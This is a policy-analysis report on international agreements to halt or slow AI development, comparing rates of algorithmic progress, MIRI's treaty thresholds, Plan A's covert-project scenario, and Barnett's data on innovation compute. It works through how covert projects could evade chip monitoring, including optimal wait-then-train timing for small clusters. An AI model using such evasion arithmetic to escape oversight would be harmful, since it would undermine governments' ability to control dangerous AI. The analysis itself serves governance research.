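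The same article estimates the rate from a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants use eight H100s to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of performance as fast as they can. Every record is fully documented, so the sources of the gains are known. Nearly all of the gains came from using fewer operations, and efficiency improved about 1.61-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. This figure excludes better use of data, because contestants may not change the training data. With it included, the article's rough estimate is 2.2-fold a year.

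Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained many combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Switching from the oldest data set to the newest had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute. For recipes, the figure was 3.7 times. Making both changes was equivalent to using about 15 times as much compute, or a gain of 1.57-fold a year. This is well short of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate effects would suggest.

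These three small-scale rates cover different changes, and they would probably differ more if they all covered the same ones. The first includes the switch to transformers but not data improvements, the speedrun rate includes neither, and Patel and Han's rate includes data improvements but starts after the switch.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly reduction in compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
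| Patel and Han | Model recipes and data, up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | One small model with fixed data, 2019 to 2026 | 1.61 | None |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extended to the frontier, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | None |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining, without distilled models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
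| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI (Scher's overall estimate) | Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The ranges use different levels of confidence, and Patel and Han's narrow one covers only a single standard deviation.

The experiments are also much smaller than anything a serious covert project would run. At 40 percent of its peak speed, one H100 performs 10^19 FLOP in about three and a half hours. A thousand of them could perform 10^25 FLOP in under five months, far more than the 2023 budget in the Gundlach paper. The 1.6-fold rate is therefore probably too low for such a project. But if the project aims at a fixed capability, its training runs shrink as algorithms improve, so each scale-dependent improvement helps less.

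The rate of efficiency growth also depends on which older models today's models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, a recent type. The models' efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A covert project already has transformers, so it cannot gain again from switching from LSTMs. Its future gains have to come from inventions that nobody has made yet, or from better data.

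Better data could well favour small projects. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that better data has mattered far more in recent years than nearly all the new algorithms. Anson Ho finds this plausible because larger scale cannot explain why models improved during 2025, when training compute grew little. However, the leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, and a covert project could not easily buy as much without anyone noticing.

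It is not yet known whether post-training gains depend on model size. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought therefore expects large models to benefit more, but considers the evidence inconclusive.

### Distillation and published weights

A project can also save compute by building on work that somebody else has done. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model, often using text the teacher generated. According to the Epoch AI review, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute. Estimates of a model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation looks like a roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency.

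Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to know how much compute a capability takes in total. Including distilled models makes more sense when forecasting covert projects, since a covert project does not have to train the teacher model. Scher's figures for catching up are better suited to such a forecast, at least while stronger models are available to learn from.

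Downloading published weights saves even more compute, because a project gets the model's existing abilities without doing any training. It needs only enough compute to run the model and improve it. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. A project could apply several of these techniques, though their gains may overlap, as they did in the pretraining experiments.

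The compute needed for a capability drops suddenly, rather than at a steady yearly rate, when a developer publishes a model that has it. After that, it changes only as people find ways to run the model with less compute. Distillation can bring a covert project up to the level of the best accessible model, but it does little to take the project further. For an agreement aimed at systems more dangerous than any that exist, progress beyond that level matters most. The published model reduces the work left to build those systems, but nobody has measured by how much.

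### Whether AI speeds up the research

AI models now do part of the work of improving algorithms, so algorithms may improve faster than past rates suggest. Output has clearly grown at some companies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

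More code does not necessarily mean faster algorithmic progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that by the company's internal measures, AI has not produced a sustained doubling in its pace of development, and that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used five tasks over ten business days to examine whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. Anthropic says the external findings are consistent with its own view, and it had the chance to edit METR's summary before publication.

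Even making research 1.5 times as fast would matter. If results sped up equally, the compute needed would fall by a factor of five each year instead of three.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct measurement of AI's research ability. It tests experimental taste, which is how well a researcher designs experiments on a given problem and learns from the results. The benchmark has eight tasks from AI development, including choosing training data, training language models from scratch and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but they published an example that is not in the benchmark. The task is to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a tiny model learns to predict all nine as well as possible.

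The AI under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

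A model's multiplier is the best expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that.

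The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant change in pace. This is compatible with the multiplier's acceleration if most attempts improve slowly towards the end. When an expert's last 20 hours add little to the score, a model that works only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time. The multiplier can therefore rise quickly while research results improve only modestly.

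Eight tasks are enough to show that the best models are competitive with strong experts at short experiments of this kind, but too few to establish how large the advantage is. A model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so a different set of tasks could have given a very different average. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so it has results for only seven. Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's score, because an unusual task tends to shift all the models' scores in the same direction. But the fast part of the trend had lasted only about nine months, or three doublings.

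The tasks also leave out much of what makes frontier research hard. Each one provides a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the human experts had seen their scores. Every experiment fits on a single chip, so TasteVal cannot test whether AI is good at finding improvements that help only at large scale. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a truly new component, but none of the human submissions did either.

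TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for random guessing.

If AI gets good enough at research, algorithmic progress might keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In a 2026 economic model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on research was about 60 percent of the threshold for a self-sustaining process. Their model left out experimental taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their own trend for it, a fully automated laboratory passed the threshold for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the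 research budget still went to human researchers, the laboratory passed the threshold for only the upper half of those values. Jaffe and Sherburn call such results naive extrapolations because they assume that a trend from one-chip experiments also holds for frontier research. In a report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell raises a different obstacle, which is that even millions of AI researchers might struggle to divide up their work and recombine the results.

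The 2.3-fold figure also leaves out the computing needed to run the AI researcher, because TasteVal counts only the chip time that experiments use. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which at most $100 was for 40 hours on an H100. The rest was for AI models, including the coding agent that the human experts also used. For experiments this small, running the AI costs more than the chip time it saves. The balance should improve with bigger experiments, because planning a run on 1,000 chips need not take much more thought than planning a run on one. A covert project would still need chips for both the experiments and the AI, unless it rented the AI from a company that might notice what it was doing.

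## What published plans assume about the time available

None of the main plans for slowing or stopping AI gives a date on which covert research becomes too small to find, but several contain numbers that show roughly how long their authors think an agreement could last. The two most detailed are Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Plan A lets AI advance in monitored data centres, so the danger is a hidden project that overtakes the public ones. Under the draft treaty, which stops the advance, even a slow hidden project would be a threat, because it could still reach some dangerous capability.

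### The covert project in Plan A

*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) sets out Plan A as a year-by-year scenario. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. The project recommends the agreement and predicts its consequences. It chose definite dates because a scenario needs them, and did not base them on how long governments could keep track of compute.

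One branch of the scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about 0.25 percent of the world's compute, which equals about 0.5 percent of what the open projects use for research.

The 500,000 figure is an assumption about how much a government might manage to hide, not about how much a covert project would need, so it cannot serve as the requirement in a crossover forecast.

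The team also estimated how much compute China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming China started a year before the deal and both sides were competent. The estimate, with 80 percent confidence, was 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 200 million. One author cites a central figure of 0.5 percent, which would be a million, and another version of the estimate had a median of 1.5 million before accounting for detection. The 500,000 is below both, and also a little below Epoch AI's estimate of what smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025.

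The covert project would still be hard to hide. Satellites find most unconcealed sites a fiftieth of its size. With chips as efficient as the new ones of late 2026, it would draw about 420 megawatts, more than xAI's Colossus did in 2025. One of the scenario's authors thinks a project this size would very likely be detected, and is more confident about 2040, because by then the scenario has lie detectors and ways to audit AI workloads without exposing private data. The plan therefore depends on detection improving during the agreement, and the reasons to expect that are much weaker than the evidence on chips.

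### Why the authors expect it to progress slowly

The main argument is that AI progress depends heavily on compute, and a covert project would have very little of it. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on research still to be done, Larsen (2026) gives the team's best guess that an intelligence explosion (a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI) would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The underlying model measures a developer's best AI by its "effective" training compute, which accounts for both the number of operations performed and the efficiency of the software.

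Larsen gives the slowdown only for a tenfold cut in compute. If the same ratio held for each further tenfold cut, a project with one two-hundredth of the compute would go about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120. In one run of the team's forecasting model, an uncontrolled takeoff takes 1.33 years to get from the first AI that can fully automate coding to superintelligence. A 60-fold slowdown would stretch that to about 80 years, and an 18-fold slowdown would stretch it to 24. Plan A needs 11 years, from 2029 to 2040.

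That is a comfortable margin if the extrapolation is right, but the extrapolation goes well beyond the case Larsen estimated. It also assumes that the covert project has to make all its own discoveries.

The team also modeled a halt in compute growth, which a covert project would face if it could get no new chips. In the model, stopping the growth of research and training compute at the start of 2027 delays the automated coder from 2030 to 2039, which lengthens the wait from three years to twelve. The delay depends a lot on when the growth stops.

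*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* supports the general idea from outside the team. Compute and the length of tasks AI can do both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From this, and the assumption that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, the paper derives that growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI would become able to complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than if the earlier trend continued. But the model assumes that AI cannot keep improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Such improvement is the main way a small covert project could become dangerous, so the result cannot show that one would stay harmless.

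### What the covert project can copy

Plan A would make AI research public, so a covert project could read it. One of the scenario's authors estimated how much of the world's progress would leak in a usable form, assuming that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. The estimate is 38 percent if research is fully published, 24 percent if auditors pass on only selected information, and 7 percent if researchers are almost completely cut off from the outside.

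The authors accept the higher figure for the sake of safety research and public oversight. To limit the damage, they want the open projects to slow their algorithmic progress and advance mostly by adding compute, which governments can guard. Regulators would steer companies towards algorithmic improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training exercises or methods that only work at large scale. Such methods would help a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents less than they would help one with a hundred million.

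Critics have mostly attacked this part of the plan. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The scenario concedes that any covert project would immediately gain access to a new paradigm and that nobody could take it back. Another commenter replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues point in the same direction, but their figure for the transformer relies on a very long extrapolation.

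A different critic compared the hidden chips with the human brain. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, as this critic assumed, one H100 is already as fast, and 500,000 of them could run at least half a million brain-sized minds. An author answered that sudden advances that need far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that there is no obvious reason for them to become more common under Plan A. The historical record supports the first point, but it comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, whereas the middle years of Plan A have millions or billions of AI systems at the level of top human experts.

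The team thinks covert projects are much more worrying if an agreement begins after AI can automate coding, because the cheater then starts with an AI that can do research. The scenario's deal comes a year before that point. But Rodriguez and Cox report that in July 2026 the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. If that forecast is right, a deal in 2029 would begin after AI can automate coding.

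Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains. One team member estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a covert project overtakes the other countries in the deal or gets close enough to force them to act. That estimate is much less confident than the summary, in which a project on smuggled chips simply couldn't keep pace. A co-author estimates a chance of about 50 percent that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and the team member who gave the 20 percent estimate considers that the bigger danger.

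### A decade and a few decades

Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a covert project with 1.5 percent of the compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. It also predicts that chips and algorithms will improve until a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. Countries that do not trust each other could then no longer make a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers. It says the plan should be finished before then, which by its estimate means within a few decades.

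The decade is the time a hidden project of a given size would take to succeed, not a limit on how long governments can track compute.

Larsen's ratio gives a rough check on the estimate of "north of a decade". If the 1.5 percent is a share of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, the covert project has 3 million, or about a thirty-third of the compute used for open research. Its research would go about 15 times slower, so a takeoff of 1.33 years would stretch to about 20, with a range of 9 to 32. That is consistent with the estimate, though the fast end of the range falls just short of a decade.

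Plan A gives no calculation for its estimate that the period will last a few decades. Suppose that training a dangerous AI today takes 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that a well-equipped university has 100. The compute needed would have to fall a thousandfold before the university could train one. If it falls threefold a year, that takes a little over six years. At 1.6-fold a year, the rate measured in small experiments, it takes about fifteen. The period would last several decades only if algorithmic progress were much slower than it has been, or if a dangerous AI needed far more compute than 100,000 chips provide. The estimate could still be right, because Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI needs.

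Some participants in the launch discussion prefer to restrict compute and let algorithms advance. One of them thinks that heavy limits on the supply of chips would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years, and a Plan A author agrees that this is one of about five plans that can compete with Plan A. The 15 to 30 years is a judgement, given without any calculation.

Restricting compute also makes a hidden stock of chips matter more. One of the scenario's authors points out that 100,000 secret chips would give a country little advantage in Plan A, where open research has about a thousand times as many, but might give it a real advantage in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. But someone replied in the same discussion that the covert project could not get new chips either, and that other countries would see any factories and weapons it used its AI to build.

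### How MIRI chose its thresholds

The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. These limits are strict by current standards. The European Union's AI Act applies its systemic-risk rules from 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier-model law starts at 10^26.

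MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, which may be too late if the model is dangerous. A limit on training compute applies before training. It is hard to decide where to set that limit, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that predict how much better a model gets at predicting text as training compute grows, but these laws do not predict what the model will be able to do, and they hold only while algorithms and data stay the same.

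MIRI set the limit well below the frontier of late 2025, even though it did not consider the models at that frontier dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Two models then near the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Part of that distance allows for algorithmic progress before the treaty comes into force, which MIRI imagined would take one to two years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve as much as a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, enough to match DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. MIRI warned that recent progress looked much faster. At Scher's later estimate of twentyfold a year, two years of delay would make the permitted run equivalent to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as the largest training run of 2025.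 That estimate is for catching up with existing models, so it may overstate what a developer could do beyond them, but progress could still use up the allowance before anyone signs.

MIRI calls the 10^24 FLOP limit a gamble that this is too little compute to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins. Monitors would allow only algorithms from before the treaty in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so someone with a secret new algorithm would have to stay below that level to avoid detection. MIRI is therefore also betting that illicit research will not make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence.

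The two limits differ by a factor of 100. If secret research advanced as fast as open research has, at threefold a year, an unmonitored run could match a prohibited one after about four years. At 1.6-fold a year it would take almost ten years, and at twentyfold a year about a year and a half. A small illegal effort would presumably advance more slowly than a whole industry, but nobody has estimated how much more slowly.

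MIRI gave little weight to ease of monitoring when setting its limits, though it acknowledges that this consideration favours higher ones, since 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000. It concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, and relies instead on how long such a cluster would take. Performing 10^24 FLOP would take it 730 days, which would be unprecedented for a training run, and the run might be discovered in that time. The lower limit of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, although the same 16 chips could reach it in about a week.

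Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. They want the halt to last as long as safety research needs, potentially decades. Under their rule, the permitted cluster must shrink as fast as algorithms improve, so a halt that long depends heavily on stopping the improvement. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s falls to a single H100 in two and a half years.

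A partial agreement would not last as long. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably provide a couple of years.

One commenter on MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that much computation in 27 hours, and no limit on compute could prevent it. The commenter concluded that governments should plan so that they never have to enforce such a limit.

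### How long a small cluster would need

The 16-chip limit drew an objection from a reader who thought it needlessly strict. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs of the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The reader assumed that each H100 could do 10^15 operations a second and that the cluster would achieve half of that:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years

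The reader argued that the treaty could safely allow more because no existing model had caused a catastrophe. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, a cluster of 64 H100s would take about 50 years to match the frontier.

One of the treaty's authors made two corrections to the 1,980-year estimate. Developers now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed and reduces the estimate to 990 years. The treaty is also meant to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, which are 500 times smaller than the run the estimate assumed. Dividing 990 years by 500 gives about two years, in line with MIRI's 730 days. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what size of training run is dangerous, and very little was about chips.

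The same arithmetic works for clusters of other sizes. The table uses the corrected speed, at half the 8-bit peak.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 990 years |
| 64 | 6 months | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 500,000 | 33 minutes | 12 days |

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites find with any consistency, could repeat the largest run of 2025 in 19 months without better algorithms. The covert project in Plan A could do it in 12 days. It could therefore reach today's frontier easily, and the argument that it would progress slowly applies only to getting beyond that frontier.

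These times cover one successful run and leave out the experiments and failed attempts before it. A second commenter added that 16 chips do not have enough memory for a frontier training run, so they could not complete one even in 990 years.

The reader's allowance for better algorithms was too small, as another reply pointed out. At threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes just over two years, and progress would not then stop for the remaining 48. A patient project would do best to wait for better algorithms and train later. If the run would take *T* years today, and the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, a project that waits *t* years finishes after

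*t* + *T* ÷ *g*^*t* years

With 16 H100s and a *T* of 990 years, if training efficiency improves threefold a year, the best choice is to wait a little over six years and then train for eleven months, finishing after 7.3 years. The project would take about 15 years if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, and less than four if it improves tenfold. A smaller training run would usually mean a smaller model, which would also ease the memory problem.

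All of this assumes that somebody keeps producing better algorithms and that the project can get them. If research stopped everywhere, the 990-year figure would still hold. The small-cluster calculation is therefore reassuring only as long as the treaty's restrictions on research are effective.

### Thresholds without dates

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that four set numerical limits. Besides the draft treaty, these are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, all from 2025. Some of them also limit a cluster's speed. The table converts those speed limits to H100-equivalents, counting one H100 as 10^15 operations a second.

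| Proposal | Prohibited training run | Licensed or monitored run | Prohibited cluster | Licensed or monitored cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None given | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 100 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 | 1,000 |

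The smallest runs that the proposals prohibit differ in compute by a factor of 1,000. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the smallest run banned by the strictest proposal would, in a little over six years, achieve about as much as the smallest run banned by the loosest does today. The cluster limits also vary widely in how easily outsiders could check them. Satellites have a reasonable chance of finding an undisguised site at either of the prohibited sizes, but not one with 16 or 100 H100-equivalents.

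Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden capacity will fail first. They add that if tracking new chips works, the search is needed only when the agreement begins, because no more chips can reach hidden sites afterwards. The hidden stock would then be largest on the first day, and any later danger would come from better algorithms running on the same chips.

They leave the question of how fast thresholds fall to future work, so they do not say when the search would fail. They consider only technical limits, and warn that legal and commercial obstacles, or objections based on national sovereignty, may make an agreement fail sooner.

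The table below compares the plans. None combines an estimate of the compute that covert research needs with a measurement of the smallest detectable amount, so none derives a date when covert research would need too little compute to be detected.

| Author | Requirement | Detection assumed | Time implied | Derived or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | None; assumes a covert project of 500,000 H100-equivalents | 0.1 to 1.4 percent of world compute could be diverted without clear evidence | Deal in 2029, superintelligence in 2040 | Dates assumed; slow covert progress modelled |
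| Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A | Hardware a university might own | All but 1.5 percent of chips found | Over a decade for a covert project; a few decades before deals become impossible | Decade attributed to the project's calculation; few decades assumed |
| Commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post | None | None stated | 15 to 30 years from limiting compute | Assumed |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP, described as a gamble | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, though 16 is probably too few to monitor reliably | Two years for 16 H100s to reach the limit; a halt of potentially decades | Two years derived; length of halt assumed |
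| Koopmanschap and Barten | None; any threshold | Mostly works down to 10,000 H100-equivalents without concealment | None | No date given |

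## How an agreement would change the trends

The measured rates of progress in chips and algorithms come from a period when companies spent heavily on AI research, published much of it and bought as many new chips as they could. An agreement would change those conditions, so the rates might not hold. A covert project's progress in algorithms would depend on whether governments restrict research itself or only the compute it uses, and on how much of the permitted research the project can read. Its hardware would depend on whether factories keep making AI chips and on how long the project can keep its old ones running.

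### How much compute past innovations took

If inventing better algorithms takes a lot of compute, limiting compute will slow that work. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. This is the analysis behind Scher's remark about clusters too small to detect. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty.

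For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the hardware capacity, meaning the combined speed of the chips. The two measures can differ greatly. The inventors of the transformer trained their models on a single machine with eight P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. All their experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed could do in about 28 hours. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among many chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s but hardly any operations, because its inventors didn't have to fully train a model to see that the method worked. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations.

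Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. A cap on total operations, set at the compute used to train the 2019 language model GPT-2, would also have ruled out only about half. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so under its hardware limit alone, an unmonitored laboratory could still have developed at least half of these innovations.

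The compute used for new innovations is rising, though. Among those that used more than a negligible amount, total operations grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold a year (1.4 to 2.8). If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and a cap of eight H100s will exclude far more than half of new innovations. But a site with 1,000 H100s is about a tenth of the size that satellites can usually find. At that rate of growth, the median would not reach 10,000 H100s until about 2031.

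Some of that growth probably reflects how much compute researchers had, not how much they needed. Papers from teams with more hardware used more operations. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. They might also turn to the ideas a covert project could use best, which take little compute to develop and help models that need little compute to train.

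The study counts all innovations equally, so a minor adjustment counts as much as the transformer. A cap would slow progress a lot if most of the gains came from the half of the innovations that took more compute, but it would hardly matter if they came from the other half. The transformer is a worrying case because Gundlach and colleagues credit it with most of the pretraining gain between 2012 and 2023, yet it is among the innovations in Barnett's list that took the least compute. However, other teams later used far more compute to find out how well transformers work at large scale, and Barnett's totals leave out such follow-up work. They also leave out failed experiments, the unpublished methods of closed companies and everything in post-training.

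If the two halves were equally valuable, a cap that ruled out one of them would reduce a threefold yearly gain to its square root, about 1.7-fold. The compute needed for a fixed capability would then fall tenfold in a little over four years instead of two. That delay would be useful, but an agreement meant to last decades would need more. Barnett concludes that caps on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as laws.

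### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the draft treaty's compute limits meaningful. With gradual progress, the limits would have to be lowered every year. A sudden advance could be worse, because monitors would have no warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need so little compute that the treaty couldn't control them at all.

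The ban would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for training it outside monitored facilities. It would also cover the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in manufacturing them. If governments fully enforced the ban, algorithms and performance per watt would stop improving. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Nobody could publish or teach the prohibited work, so a covert project would start with whatever was public when the ban began and have to make every later discovery itself.

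Barnett's results suggest that monitoring chips cannot enforce such a ban, because so much of the forbidden work fits on hardware the treaty does not regulate. Scher and colleagues rely on monitoring people instead. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview many of them and to protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of illegal research, but inspectors would find it only if someone used it in a monitored run.

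AI that can do research would weaken this approach, because chips could replace some of the people inspectors hoped to interview. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing such research substantially, which made monitoring easier. That judgement is harder to defend now, because a year later Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model used experimental compute more efficiently than strong human experts on short research tasks. If a treaty started now, inspectors would have to monitor what existing models were doing as well as who was training new ones, and Scher and colleagues say this would take more invasive controls.

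Nobody has measured how fast a small, isolated team would improve algorithms under a ban. In a forum argument about a different plan, one of Plan A's authors imagined a covert project making one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress between 2030 and 2040, or 1.26- to 1.58-fold a year. The upper end is close to the rates measured in small experiments, but the range comes from a hypothetical story, not a forecast.

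### Publishing the research

Plan A would instead make nearly all frontier research public as it happened, including code, documentation and experimental results. It calls this total research transparency. Companies would still have to protect model weights and some training data. The AI Futures Project sees it as a benefit that dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier, but a covert project could catch up in the same way.

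*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* accepts this, and calls poor regulation a bigger danger than covert projects. Officials who want to know whether a training method is safe now have to ask the companies that profit from it. Publication would let academics, rival companies and courts check the companies' claims. It would also remove a reason to race, since no company could keep a better algorithm to itself.

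An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by a METR staff member, supports the idea from experience. When METR investigated the risks at AI companies, its staff had to justify each question in advance, and for months only a small group could discuss the answers because the companies were still deciding what to redact. Under full transparency, outsiders could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about, and checking whether a company was following a rule would be almost trivial. The essay concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China, but it does not consider what a covert project would learn.

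The transparency plan gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three policies. The table converts these guesses into rates, assuming that open research cuts the compute needed threefold a year and that a leak of 67 percent gives the covert project a gain of 3^0.67, or 2.1-fold. The project's own discoveries would add to this gain.

| Policy | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Yearly gain from leaks | Gain over ten years |
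|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% | 2.1-fold | 1,600-fold |
| Let out only redacted reports, though researchers come and go | 47% | 1.7-fold | 175-fold |
| Confine researchers and auditors to the site | 14% | 1.2-fold | 5-fold |
| Ban the research | Nothing new to leak | None | None |

The last row assumes that the ban works. The transparency plan similarly assumes that nobody would discover new algorithms during a shutdown of compute-intensive research. Barnett's study gives good reason to doubt this unless the ban also covers small experiments.

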